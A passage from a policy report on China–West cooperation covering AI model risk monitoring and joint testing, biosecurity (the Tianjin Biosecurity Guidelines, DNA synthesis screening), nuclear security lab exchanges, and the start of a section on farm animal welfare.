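Concordia AI's staff keep appearing in these documents, much as the same scientists keep signing the IDAIS statements. This makes Concordia AI a reliable partner for Western authors, but it also means that a few people represent a large and varied Chinese field. An agenda provides no research funding, so its influence depends on whether laboratories and funders in both countries take up the problems it lists.

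### Testing the same models separately

The clearest cases of governments testing models together do not involve China. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. That year an international network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China, also ran a joint testing trial. The trial used two members' software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). General testing software like this reveals little about any country's secrets, so Chinese institutes could use it without joining the network.

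Separate testing is more practical between China and the West. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking its developer, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Neither side has to share its test questions with the other. But each side may discover a danger only after a model's release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

Concordia AI runs the broadest Chinese effort of this kind, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The post *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control in models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Companies publish their own test results, but each chooses its own tests, and one-off outside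 evaluations cannot show how risks change over time. The platform addresses both problems by tracking many companies' models from quarter to quarter.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. By contrast, its May 2026 report had found that safeguards against misuse were improving. Both findings can be true, because a model that refuses dangerous requests more often may still be more dangerous overall if its abilities have grown faster than its safeguards. But the increase coincided with the new version of the platform, so it is meaningful only if Concordia AI scored older and newer models in the same way.

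Even a well-designed public index that ranks models by their dangerous abilities could help an attacker choose one. But total scores reveal far less than the test questions would, and regulators and customers in both countries can use the scores to compare companies.

Open-weight models also let one side use the other's AI to protect itself without a joint project. If Xiao Qian is right that a Z.ai model helped Hugging Face contain the break-in, Hugging Face did not have to ask Z.ai before using it.

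## Biosecurity cooperation

Chinese and American institutions jointly wrote the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines on preventing the misuse of biological research. Both governments supported the drafting, which finished in July 2021 while they were arguing over the origin of Covid-19. No other joint work in this field has progressed as far. In August 2026, however, American diplomats asked for a reference to the Guidelines to be removed from a draft treaty report.

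### What cooperation has to achieve

A pandemic can begin naturally, through a laboratory accident or through a deliberate attack. English speakers usually call protection against accidents "biosafety" and protection against theft or misuse "biosecurity", while Chinese uses 生物安全 for both. This helps explain why Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, a leading Chinese group on deliberate misuse, has "Biosafety" in its English name.

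Biosecurity cooperation has four main tasks. For early warning of outbreaks, countries need prompt reports, samples and genome sequences from wherever a disease appears. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens need trained staff and safe procedures. Companies that make DNA to order need to check that nobody is buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Scientists need shared norms against biological weapons research, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975, has no inspectors.

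China trains people from developing countries in laboratory safety. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Wuhan Institute of Virology ran eight workshops between 2017 and 2025. Xue (2023) reports in *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers* that 124 scientists and laboratory managers from 48 countries attended these workshops from 2018 to 2023.

Besides the Tianjin centre, the main Chinese body in unofficial talks is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is close to the foreign ministry. The American participants are the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research group in Baltimore, and the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that grew out of NTI's work, develops tools for screening DNA orders.

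### How the Tianjin Guidelines came about

The Tianjin centre drafted a model code of conduct for biologists, which China and Pakistan submitted to a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. In June 2018 the university, China's foreign ministry and the treaty's secretariat held a workshop in Tianjin, where a former chair of the treaty's meetings suggested naming the code after the city (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021, *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*).

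In January 2021 Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of more than 140 science academies, joined the Tianjin team to rewrite the text. They held online workshops on 8 April and 26 May, and on 29 June the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins teams presented the draft together to experts from the treaty's member states. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed it on 7 July. The US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry both supported the work (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021).

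The division of labour was sensible. China had a proposal and a route into the treaty talks, but a code from two governments could easily have looked like a diplomatic project. Johns Hopkins and the academies involved scientists from other countries in writing it, though accounts differ on how many. Wang and colleagues report that more than 20 scientists from 16 countries on four continents took part in the workshops. China's ambassador later told the UN that the discussions had involved scientists from 21 countries. The InterAcademy Partnership refers to six continents, perhaps because it counted people who commented outside the workshops.

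### What the Guidelines say

The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021) contains the full text, which is under two pages long. The text's ten sections cover scientists' ethics, their legal duties, honest and careful research, the welfare of people and animals in experiments, managing risks during a project, training, publication, contact with the public, institutions' duties, and international cooperation.

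Under the Guidelines, a team that finds a mutation that might help a bird flu virus spread between mammals, for example, should consider misuse at every stage of the project. Its university should have a system for overseeing such risks, and the journal should weigh the benefits of publishing against the dangers. The Guidelines define "scientists" broadly, so the duties also apply to funders and managers.

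But the Guidelines do not list experiments that nobody should do, specify who decides whether the team may publish the mutation, or provide any means of enforcement. Institutions can adapt them to very different legal systems, which made agreement easier, but two universities could both follow them and reach opposite decisions about the same experiment.

### The dispute at the Biological Weapons Convention

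*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*, an April 2022 working paper by China and Pakistan that Brazil co-sponsored, asked the treaty's next review conference to endorse the Guidelines. It also asked for member states to share their experience of promoting the Guidelines and to report the results to the following conference. The second request has attracted less attention, but it might have been more useful, because it would have produced a record of who was using the Guidelines.

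The conference met that November and December and did neither. American diplomats favoured endorsement, and a delegation from Johns Hopkins went to Geneva to argue for it, but treaty members decide by consensus. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, lists endorsement among several widely supported ideas that negotiators removed in search of an agreement. The conference also had to deal with Russian allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022), China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the Guidelines had "received wide support". That was true, but it left out that the conference had not endorsed them.

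The American position then changed. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the United States refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines without mentioning any other guidelines. Guthrie cites this as an example of how domestic political change alters what countries say in Geneva.

By August 2026 the draft only asked states to "acknowledge" the development of the Tianjin Guidelines, after a sentence encouraging the use of codes of conduct in general. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the debate, the United States could accept the general sentence but wanted to delete the one about Tianjin. China asked why, and said it had already made its "maximum compromise" by giving up "endorse". Russia wanted to keep only the Tianjin sentence. India did not oppose a reference, but pointed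 out that three non-governmental institutions had produced the Guidelines outside the treaty, with about 20 participants. Canada was happy with the draft as it stood.

According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the negotiators have one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the next review conference in 2027. Even if they keep the sentence, it will not require anyone to act.

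### Whether anyone changed their practice

The best-documented change is at Tianjin University, which wrote the first draft of the Guidelines. By December 2023 it had offered 1,200 students two courses on biosafety, ethics and law, using the Guidelines as a basis. Xue, who works at the Tianjin centre, says no technical university in China had offered such courses before. Students of automation and architecture, as well as medicine and biology, took one of the courses. This is progress in teaching, but the figures come from the university and do not show whether any student later handled an experiment differently.

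Elsewhere, most of the evidence concerns the circulation of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* reports that the academies' network and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent the Guidelines to their members. Tianjin University says that a global framework on biological risks treats them as a "high-level principle". None of these accounts names a laboratory that stopped an experiment, a funder that added a condition or a journal that withheld a detail because of the Guidelines.

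A survey of biosecurity teaching projects found too few people trained in ethics and the humanities and too little translated material (London Metropolitan University, *"Major improvement" needed in biosecurity education of life scientists, say experts*, 2022). Western charities could help with both of these practical obstacles at modest cost.

Supporters of the Tianjin Guidelines hoped to repeat the success of the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar 2015 code for chemists that professional associations built into their training. But the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty had commissioned the Hague code and could promote it. The biological weapons treaty has no such body, so the Tianjin Guidelines would probably have spread more slowly even with a formal endorsement.

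### The dispute over the origin of Covid-19

China presented the Guidelines in Geneva at a bad time. South China Morning Post's *China proposes global code of conduct* noted that China was then in a dispute with the United States over where Covid-19 came from.

The White House has stated since April 2025 that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. American intelligence agencies have been less certain. The CIA concluded in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. China denies that any laboratory leaked the virus. It says that it shared information promptly, that a joint study with the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2021 found a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", and that investigators should now look in other countries, including the United States.

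A WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested COVID-19 had spread to people from animals. But it could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied information the group had asked for, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of work at the Wuhan laboratories. China's refusal leaves the question open, though it doesn't prove that there was an accident. The continuing doubt damages Chinese scientists who had nothing to do with the refusal.

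The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has made cooperation risky for scientists and funders. Chinese researchers who send samples from early in an outbreak abroad may be providing evidence against their own government, and Americans who fund Chinese laboratories may have to justify it to Congress. In 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years. In January 2025 it imposed a five-year ban on EcoHealth Alliance, the New York charity that had passed American research money to the institute.

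### Limits on samples, data, money and staff

Both countries now restrict the material that joint research needs. Under Chinese rules from 2019, a foreign organisation needs a Chinese partner and, for most projects, official approval to collect Chinese people's genetic material or take it abroad. Since July 2023, giving foreigners the genome sequences of more than 500 people has also required a security review. Separate rules cover the export of pathogen samples. Chinese officials say these controls protect citizens' privacy and national security.

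The US government gives similar reasons for its own rules. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has, with some exceptions, forbidden the transfer of genomic data on more than 100 Americans to China. The National Institutes of Health has also closed its restricted databases to Chinese institutions. A joint study of how genes affect the severity of an infection could now break the law in either country, though a study that shares only summary results would be easier to carry out.

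On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern. Such experiments could make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. The administration argued that this work could cause a pandemic and that the United States could not oversee it properly abroad. Beijing denies that the Wuhan Institute of Virology did gain-of-function research on coronaviruses. The American concern about oversight is reasonable, since the institute had not handed over laboratory records that its American funder requested. The ban covers federal research money, so a private foundation can still pay for a workshop on laboratory safety.

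Reuters reported in March 2020 that the Beijing office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already shrunk from about 47 people to 14 in the years before the pandemic. An American adviser who helped to train Chinese disease investigators left in July 2019. The CDC denied that losing this post had delayed news of the outbreak. Nobody can show that the adviser would have heard of it sooner, though she would have had Chinese colleagues to ask.

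In January 2026 the United States also left the WHO, which it accused of mishandling the pandemic and giving in to political pressure. China opposed the decision and had promised the organisation an extra $500 million over five years. *Biosecurity 2026* (2026), a workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research at an American national laboratory, reports that Washington has wound down several of its biosecurity institutions, including the central coordinating function in the White House. Chinese institutes therefore have fewer American officials to work with.

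### Expert talks since 2024

Private experts have kept more of their contacts than officials have. *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) came out of a June 2024 meeting in Tianjin, the ninth in its series and the first in China since 2019. Even so, in September 2025 Yanzhong Huang, a global health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, still described a "years-long impasse" in the subtitle of *Why US-China health and drugs cooperation must top Trump-Xi agenda* (Huang, 2025).

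NTI and CACDA hold a series of meetings on biosecurity, including one in Beijing in November 2025. The resulting *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, from February 2026, calls for more cooperation against misuse by non-state groups, joint assessment of new risks (including those from AI) and investment in technical safeguards. The two organisations also report "significant agreement" on the risks facing both countries.

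The statement focuses on non-state groups and leaves out what each government suspects the other of doing, which is probably why CACDA could sign it. It sets no deadlines, so the next round should show whether the two organisations have carried out any joint assessments.

AI has made biosecurity cooperation more urgent. The Center for Global Security Research says the combination of AI and biology went from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years. The chair of the treaty talks said in August 2026 that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, proposes that China and the United States cooperate on the biological risks of open-weight models. They could compare safeguards without exchanging sensitive tests for biological misuse.

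### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders compares each sequence with known dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. If only some companies do this, a buyer refused by one can try another.

American rules still have large gaps. Guidance has existed since 2010, and a later framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* explains that this requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025 and did not bind companies or privately funded customers. On 5 May, Trump's order on pathogen research directed officials to revise or replace the framework. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* supports a bill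 from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening compulsory for every company that sells to American customers. The bill would cover a Chinese company's exports to the United States, but not its sales in China.

Chinese companies matter because of their share of the DNA synthesis market, which Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, puts at about an eighth in 2023 (0.9 billion yuan out of 7.16 billion worldwide). Zhang's centre in Tianjin has surveyed the Chinese industry and is working on screening tools.

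Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) argue in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* that lists of known pathogens are no longer enough, because scientists can now make genes and microbes that fit no existing category, and AI is speeding this up. They propose new tools that would supplement the lists and gradually replace them. Developing these tools suits cooperation because neither side has a finished system to protect. But a tool that can identify an unfamiliar sequence as dangerous also contains information about what makes it dangerous, so the partners would have to be careful about what they published.

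### What can go ahead without government consent

Few projects are entirely free of government influence, but some need only routine permission, while others need a political decision.

| Proposal | Who could start it | What they need from governments |
|---|---|---|
| Courses and codes based on the Guidelines | Universities and learned societies | Little beyond normal approval |
| Common standards for screening DNA orders | DNA companies and research centres | Little for a voluntary standard; a law to bind every company |
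| Expert talks on AI and biology | NTI, CACDA and universities | Visas and permission to travel |
| Exchange of samples or human genetic data | Laboratories | Formal approval, which either side may refuse |
| Endorsement or inspections under the treaty | Only governments | Consensus among the treaty's members |

Voluntary screening is the best of these. It deals directly with misuse, Chinese and Western specialists already work on it, and companies have a commercial reason to want their competitors to follow the same rules. However, a malicious buyer would look for the companies least willing to screen. Regulators in both countries could still make a common standard compulsory later. Courses are even easier to start, but their effect is much harder to measure.

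Early warning depends most on governments, but scientists have occasionally provided it themselves. On 11 January 2020, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted the first genome of the new coronavirus online on behalf of his colleague Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai, who had no official permission to release it. This allowed researchers abroad to start designing tests and vaccines at once. The next day, Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

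## Nuclear security cooperation

Chinese and American nuclear weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories in the 1980s. The laboratories began a formal exchange in the mid-1990s, but it collapsed in 1999 amid accusations of spying. Civilian nuclear institutes from the two countries were working together again by 2005, but the weapons laboratories had not resumed their exchange as of 2017.

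The civilian institutes worked on nuclear security, which was an easier subject than arms control. Nuclear security means keeping uranium, plutonium and finished weapons away from thieves and saboteurs, and neither government wants terrorists to get Chinese uranium. Arms control requires each government to limit the weapons it builds, tests or deploys and to reveal facts about its arsenal, which is harder for China because it has far fewer warheads than the United States.

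### Guarding and counting nuclear material

Fences, alarms and armed guards can keep outsiders away from nuclear material but are less useful against an employee with a pass, so nuclear sites also need material accounting. Staff measure the material they have, add what arrives, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with a new measurement. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for".

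Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. It receives 20 kg and sends out 30 kg, so it should have 90 kg left. Staff find only 89.6 kg, but their instruments could be wrong by 0.5 kg in total, so the 0.4 kg gap may be just measurement error. An employee who stole 0.4 kg every month would have 25 kg in a little over five years, roughly the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as enough for a bomb. The plant would catch the thief sooner if it had better instruments, or if a manager noticed that the errors always went in the same direction.

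Chinese rules from 1990 require this calculation. In *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, Busch (2002) argued that the rules were good but enforcement was lax. He wrote that China relied mostly on "guards, guns, and gates" and the loyalty of its workers, and he feared that this system would fail in a political crisis, as the similar Soviet system had. *The Regulation and Technology of Chinese Nuclear Material Accounting* (2014) is more favourable, crediting China's laws and its operators' procedures for the fact that no Chinese site has reported a loss.

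The lack of reported losses is weak evidence that none occurred, because staff at a plant with poor measurements might not notice a theft. But Busch had little direct information about Chinese sites and based much of his case on the Soviet example, and the upheaval he feared has not happened.

### How the laboratory exchange began

The visits of the 1980s were meant only to help Americans learn about a secretive programme, and they ended after the Tiananmen Square killings in June 1989. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes how Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist who had visited Los Alamos, later arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. They learned about the depth and geology of the tunnels at the Lop Nur test site, which helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

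In February 1994 six senior officials from China's nuclear complex toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), the State Department asked that July for scientific contacts to support its arms control policy. In January 1995 the directors of the three laboratories wrote to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted.

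The United States wanted the exchange mainly because it was trying to get China to join a treaty banning nuclear tests and because it suspected Chinese organisations of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. China's weapons scientists had missed the decades of negotiations in which their American and Soviet counterparts learned how to verify treaties. In the Pulitzer Center's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017), Nancy Hayden of Sandia, who took part in the exchange, remembered them as "eager to soak up whatever knowledge we could share". But when the Americans asked for "transparency", the Chinese recoiled. Hayden explained that the word reminded them of the Cultural Revolution, when people had to write confessions and inform on their families.

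At its peak, the exchange funded the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Each country covered its own costs, so no American money went to China.

US officials also closely supervised the exchanges. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part, describes the controls in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Officials from several departments and the White House approved every subject in advance. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where staff did classified work, except the director's office for courtesy visits. Americans travelling to China went as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterwards.

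### What the laboratories did together

The laboratories started with workshops. In spring 1997 Sandia taught a two-week course in Beijing on designing protection for nuclear sites. That August, 18 scientists from the Chinese academy's base in Mianyang attended a workshop in Beijing on export controls. The Americans explained how weapons scientists help their government decide which technologies to control, and a representative of the academy said China's government should listen to its own weapons experts in the same way.

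The Chinese side also refused some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries study the seismic signals from mining explosions, so that monitors would not mistake the explosions for nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, declined because the data might reveal how powerful past tests had been. The fear was reasonable, given what American visitors had learned from the tunnels at Lop Nur.

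The exchange's largest project was a model storage site at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute outside Beijing, which opened on 21 July 1998. It demonstrated how to protect nuclear material and account for it within a single system. Motion detectors, metal detectors and hand-shape scanners controlled access to the material, and radiation detectors would reveal anyone carrying it out. The site also had instruments to measure the material, a bar-code inventory and seals that showed tampering. China supplied the building, the fence and the measuring instruments, and the United States supplied most of the rest. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual introduction to the subject.

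The demonstration showed Chinese specialists what a modern system looked like, but it did not make China's existing stocks safer. That would have required similar equipment at working sites. The scientists planned to try one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant next, and by late 1998 they also hoped to study seismic monitoring with the Northwest Institute, which had refused two years earlier. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998), a paper for an arms control seminar in Shanghai, discussed the US and China practising test-ban inspections together.

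### The Cox Report

None of these plans went ahead. In June 1998 the US House of Representatives had set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. The committee took up the nuclear laboratories only in the last two months of its work. The White House released some of the committee's conclusions in January 1999, and the public version of the Cox Report followed on 25 May. It ran to about 900 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service, of which only 35 dealt with nuclear weapons.

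Those pages contained the most dramatic claim, that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. The committee also criticised the laboratory exchange. Official discussions were supposed to cover only arms control and material accounting, but the committee believed the visits helped China identify and approach American weapons scientists.

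China made the first cancellations in February 1999, three months before the public report came out. The Northwest Institute said the seismic work would have to wait for a better time, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would provoke more anger. All contact under the exchange soon stopped. In 2002, according to Busch, the American laboratories still had no authority to resume it.

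In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American physicist at Los Alamos, on 59 counts. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of illegally retaining defence information. The government dropped the other 58.

### Whether the exchange leaked secrets

Johnston and colleagues found no evidence in the Cox Report that the exchange had helped China's weapons programme. They pointed out that China had been building nuclear weapons for 35 years and could have learned much from its own research and from published sources.

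Di Capua was defending his own programme and employer, so his chapter is not an independent audit. The committee had also kept part of its evidence secret. A separate review by a presidential advisory board found that the US Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, had a dismal record on security. But the board criticised the laboratories in general, and an official at one of them told Busch that investigators had cleared the exchange of any part in the espionage scandal. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, has said he doubts that any espionage that occurred had anything to do with the exchange.

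It is harder to answer the Cox Committee's narrower point that any meeting with weapons scientists gives an intelligence service a chance to learn who they are and what they know. American intelligence used its own visits to China in this way. Careful supervision reduces this risk but cannot remove it, so a government has to weigh it against the benefits, which the committee hardly discussed.

Many Chinese scientists felt insulted. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist then at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing, told the Pulitzer Center that the Chinese academy's director, Hu Side, wanted an apology before the exchange could resume. China also wanted the United States to acknowledge that the earlier work had been legal and benefited both sides. The United States refused. Bunn called both governments "excessively stiff-necked".

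### The academies' dialogue and glossary

A quieter series of meetings continued. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, has held talks with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control since 1988. Several of the Americans in these Track 2 talks had spent their careers advising on nuclear weapons. Wolfgang Panofsky, a critic of the Cox Report, had chaired the American committee.

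In 2008 the two groups published a glossary that matches about 1,000 nuclear terms in English and Chinese. Some are easy to misunderstand. "Deterrence" is usually translated as 威慑, which can also suggest threatening someone to make them give way, so a Chinese reader may take an American statement about deterrence as a threat. Chinese specialists have a separate term for nuclear security, 核安保, which avoids the double meaning of *anquan*. But the Chinese name for the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of meetings between world leaders, used 核安全, which can equally mean nuclear safety.

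Chinese and American scientists finished the glossary, which included arms control, nine years after the Cox Report, while the laboratory exchange remained suspended. The academies had no classified sites to protect and did not need the Department of Energy to approve their programme. The glossary does not show that either side has changed its policy.

### The return of civilian cooperation

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 made the security of nuclear material an urgent concern in Washington. Busch suggested restarting work with China at civilian sites. *An Overview of the Cooperative Effort* records that the US Department of Energy later cooperated on inspecting such sites with the China Atomic Energy Authority, which oversees the civilian nuclear industry.

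In 2005 the United States and China held a second demonstration at the same institute as in 1998. It cost $6 million and covered physical protection, accounting and training, according to TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). The two countries' armed forces still had no nuclear relationship.

The largest project was a nuclear security centre in Beijing. Hui Zhang's *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* reports that Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama announced it at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, and that the two governments signed a memorandum in January 2011. The centre opened in March 2016. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center runs it, and the United States provided much of the equipment. It has the capacity to train about 2,000 people a year.

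The centre has a mock vault where engineers test ways of slowing down thieves, including razor wire that drops from the ceiling and machines that fill the room with fog. Security forces practise elsewhere on the site in artificial wind, rain and lightning. A team from Kazakhstan trained there in April 2017. That summer the centre's scientists analysed uranium pellets in an IAEA exercise with 30 other laboratories, and got the best result on at least one measurement. The US Department of Energy obtained an exception to American law so that it could send the centre a very small amount of plutonium for calibrating instruments.

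Joint work continued after that. *U.S. - China Collaborations on Nuclear Reference Materials* (Croce, Brisson et al., 2019) has co-authors from American laboratories and from the Chinese organisation that runs the centre. The IAEA has since made the centre one of its official partners for nuclear security technology, so it has work even when relations with the United States are poor. There is much less public evidence of joint technical work with Americans since 2019.

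Chinese and American scientists also worked together in Africa. China had built a small research reactor in Ghana that ran on weapons-grade uranium. The China Institute of Atomic Energy and Argonne, an American national laboratory, spent years designing a new core that used safer fuel but produced enough neutrons for the reactor's research. They tested it in Beijing and installed it in Ghana in July 2017. In August an aircraft took the old core, with about 1 kg of highly enriched uranium, back to China. A similar reactor in Nigeria was converted in 2018.

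Removing the uranium from Ghana is the clearest success in the record of this cooperation. The amount was much too small for a bomb on its own, but there is now one fewer place from which uranium could be stolen.

### Arms control talks and their funding

Talks on nuclear weapons have been less successful. For about two decades, Chinese and American scholars and former officials held a semi-official dialogue on nuclear strategy. Reuters reported in 2024 that the dialogue had stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew funding in 2019. Participants met again in Shanghai in March 2024, as private experts. According to Reuters, the Chinese delegates told the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan.

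The Chinese and American governments held arms control talks in November 2023, their first in almost five years. In July 2024 China suspended further talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two presidents still issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, but the suspension had removed the regular meeting at which officials could have discussed what the statement meant in practice.

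Private money has become scarcer too. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear policy work, announced that it would leave the field. An outside evaluation had cast doubt on whether its programme could achieve its main aim of reducing the world's stocks of weapons-usable material. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated that the field's philanthropic income would fall from nearly $50 million a year to just over $30 million. Other donors have since made up part of the loss, but the total is still small for a field that covers every nuclear-armed country. A dialogue with China costs little, but it needs the same staff and interpreters every year, and a funder can easily cut it when the meetings produce no visible result.

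Travel and politics also discourage people from taking part. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a think tank study of cooperation in several fields, reports that Chinese experts fear questioning at the American border, while Americans remember China's detention of two Canadians from 2018 to 2021. Both governments have shown less interest in new ideas from unofficial talks. Chinese experts who propose ideas that depart from the Party's position risk damaging their careers, and some now spend more time on dialogues with other countries.

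New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China has refused to join three-way talks on a replacement, saying that countries with far larger arsenals should make cuts first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in early 2025 China had about 600 warheads and the American military about 3,700. China's total was growing faster than any other country's. Some Chinese strategists also worry that measures to make a crisis less dangerous would leave the United States freer to provoke one.

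### Shared interests and political crises

The laboratory exchange stopped within weeks during the political crisis of 1999, even though it was cheap, carefully supervised and approved by both governments. Both countries still had as much reason to protect nuclear material as they had in 1998. The exchange is therefore a counterexample to the claim, often made by supporters of technical cooperation, that shared interests will keep such work going through political crises.

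Besides serving a shared interest, the later projects had civilian institutes as their Chinese partners, so American politicians could not easily accuse them of helping China build bombs. Each project also had a definite task that both governments wanted done. CSIS similarly concludes from cases such as the American and Soviet campaign against smallpox that cooperation between rivals is safest when each government can see what it gains.

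A joint project with a definite task can still lose a partner when a government changes its policy. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Chinese and American scientists were helping to redesign a reactor at Arak so that it would produce much less plutonium. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Britain took its place in the project.

Earlier cooperation makes it easier to start again. The 2005 demonstration took place at the institute that had hosted the first one, and many of the same laboratories later worked on the Beijing centre. The weapons scientists also had relationships they could resume, but their governments did not let them. In 2014 Hui Zhang was still calling for the laboratory exchange to restart, beginning with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*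 (2014). In 2017, scientists from China's weapons academy had still not taken part in work at the Beijing centre, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative had arranged some informal talks between weapons scientists from the two countries.

Without regular contact, the two sides will find it harder to work out how to verify a future treaty, or what to do about North Korea's weapons if its government collapsed. Tong Zhao also thought that closer ties could help Chinese scientists argue against China's more hawkish military scholars. Busch recommended starting with civilian sites, but acknowledged a further drawback. Most of China's weapons-usable material is probably at military sites, so security would improve last for the material that thieves would most want.

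## Farm animal welfare cooperation

Cooperation on farm animal welfare, such as teaching Chinese farmers to keep sows without crates, does not require secret knowledge. In nuclear security, by contrast, sharing a seismic record may reveal sensitive information. Foreign animal welfare charities work with Chinese farms, food companies, veterinarians and trade associations. The main difficulty is that better housing costs more.

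### The number of animals and the law

China slaughtered 719.73 million pigs in 2025, 2.4% more than the year before, and produced 34.98 million tonnes of eggs, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026). China had about 3 billion laying hens in 2021. Fish are harder to count because official statistics measure them by weight. *Developing Farmed Animal Welfare in China*, by Good Growth, a small research group that works across Asia, states that Asia produces over 85% of the world's farmed fish, most of them in China. The programmes with the most public documentation deal with pigs and chickens.

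Yang, Langford and colleagues (2025), in *From cages to cage-free*, report that China has no animal welfare legislation and no rules on how farmers house laying hens. The European Union has banned conventional cages, in which hens cannot perch, nest or bathe in dust. According to a 2018 estimate, about 90% of eggs in China come from caged hens, 9% from free-range hens and 1% from hens loose in barns. Free-range farming is an old Chinese practice, so little of the 9% is due to foreign campaigns.

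### Awards for producers

The British charity Compassion in World Farming runs its awards with the International Cooperation Committee of Animal Welfare (ICCAW), which the charity calls "government-backed". ICCAW belongs to an association that promotes international cooperation in agriculture. The partners launched the Good Pig Production Award in late 2013, with ICCAW as the Chinese administrator. According to FoodNavigator's *Chinese producers recognised at pig awards* (2014), they sent out 3,000 application forms, received 62 entries and chose 13 winners. Eight of the winners collected their awards in London during a tour of British pig farms. According to Compassion in World Farming (2015), a Ministry of Agriculture official helped present the awards in China the following year.

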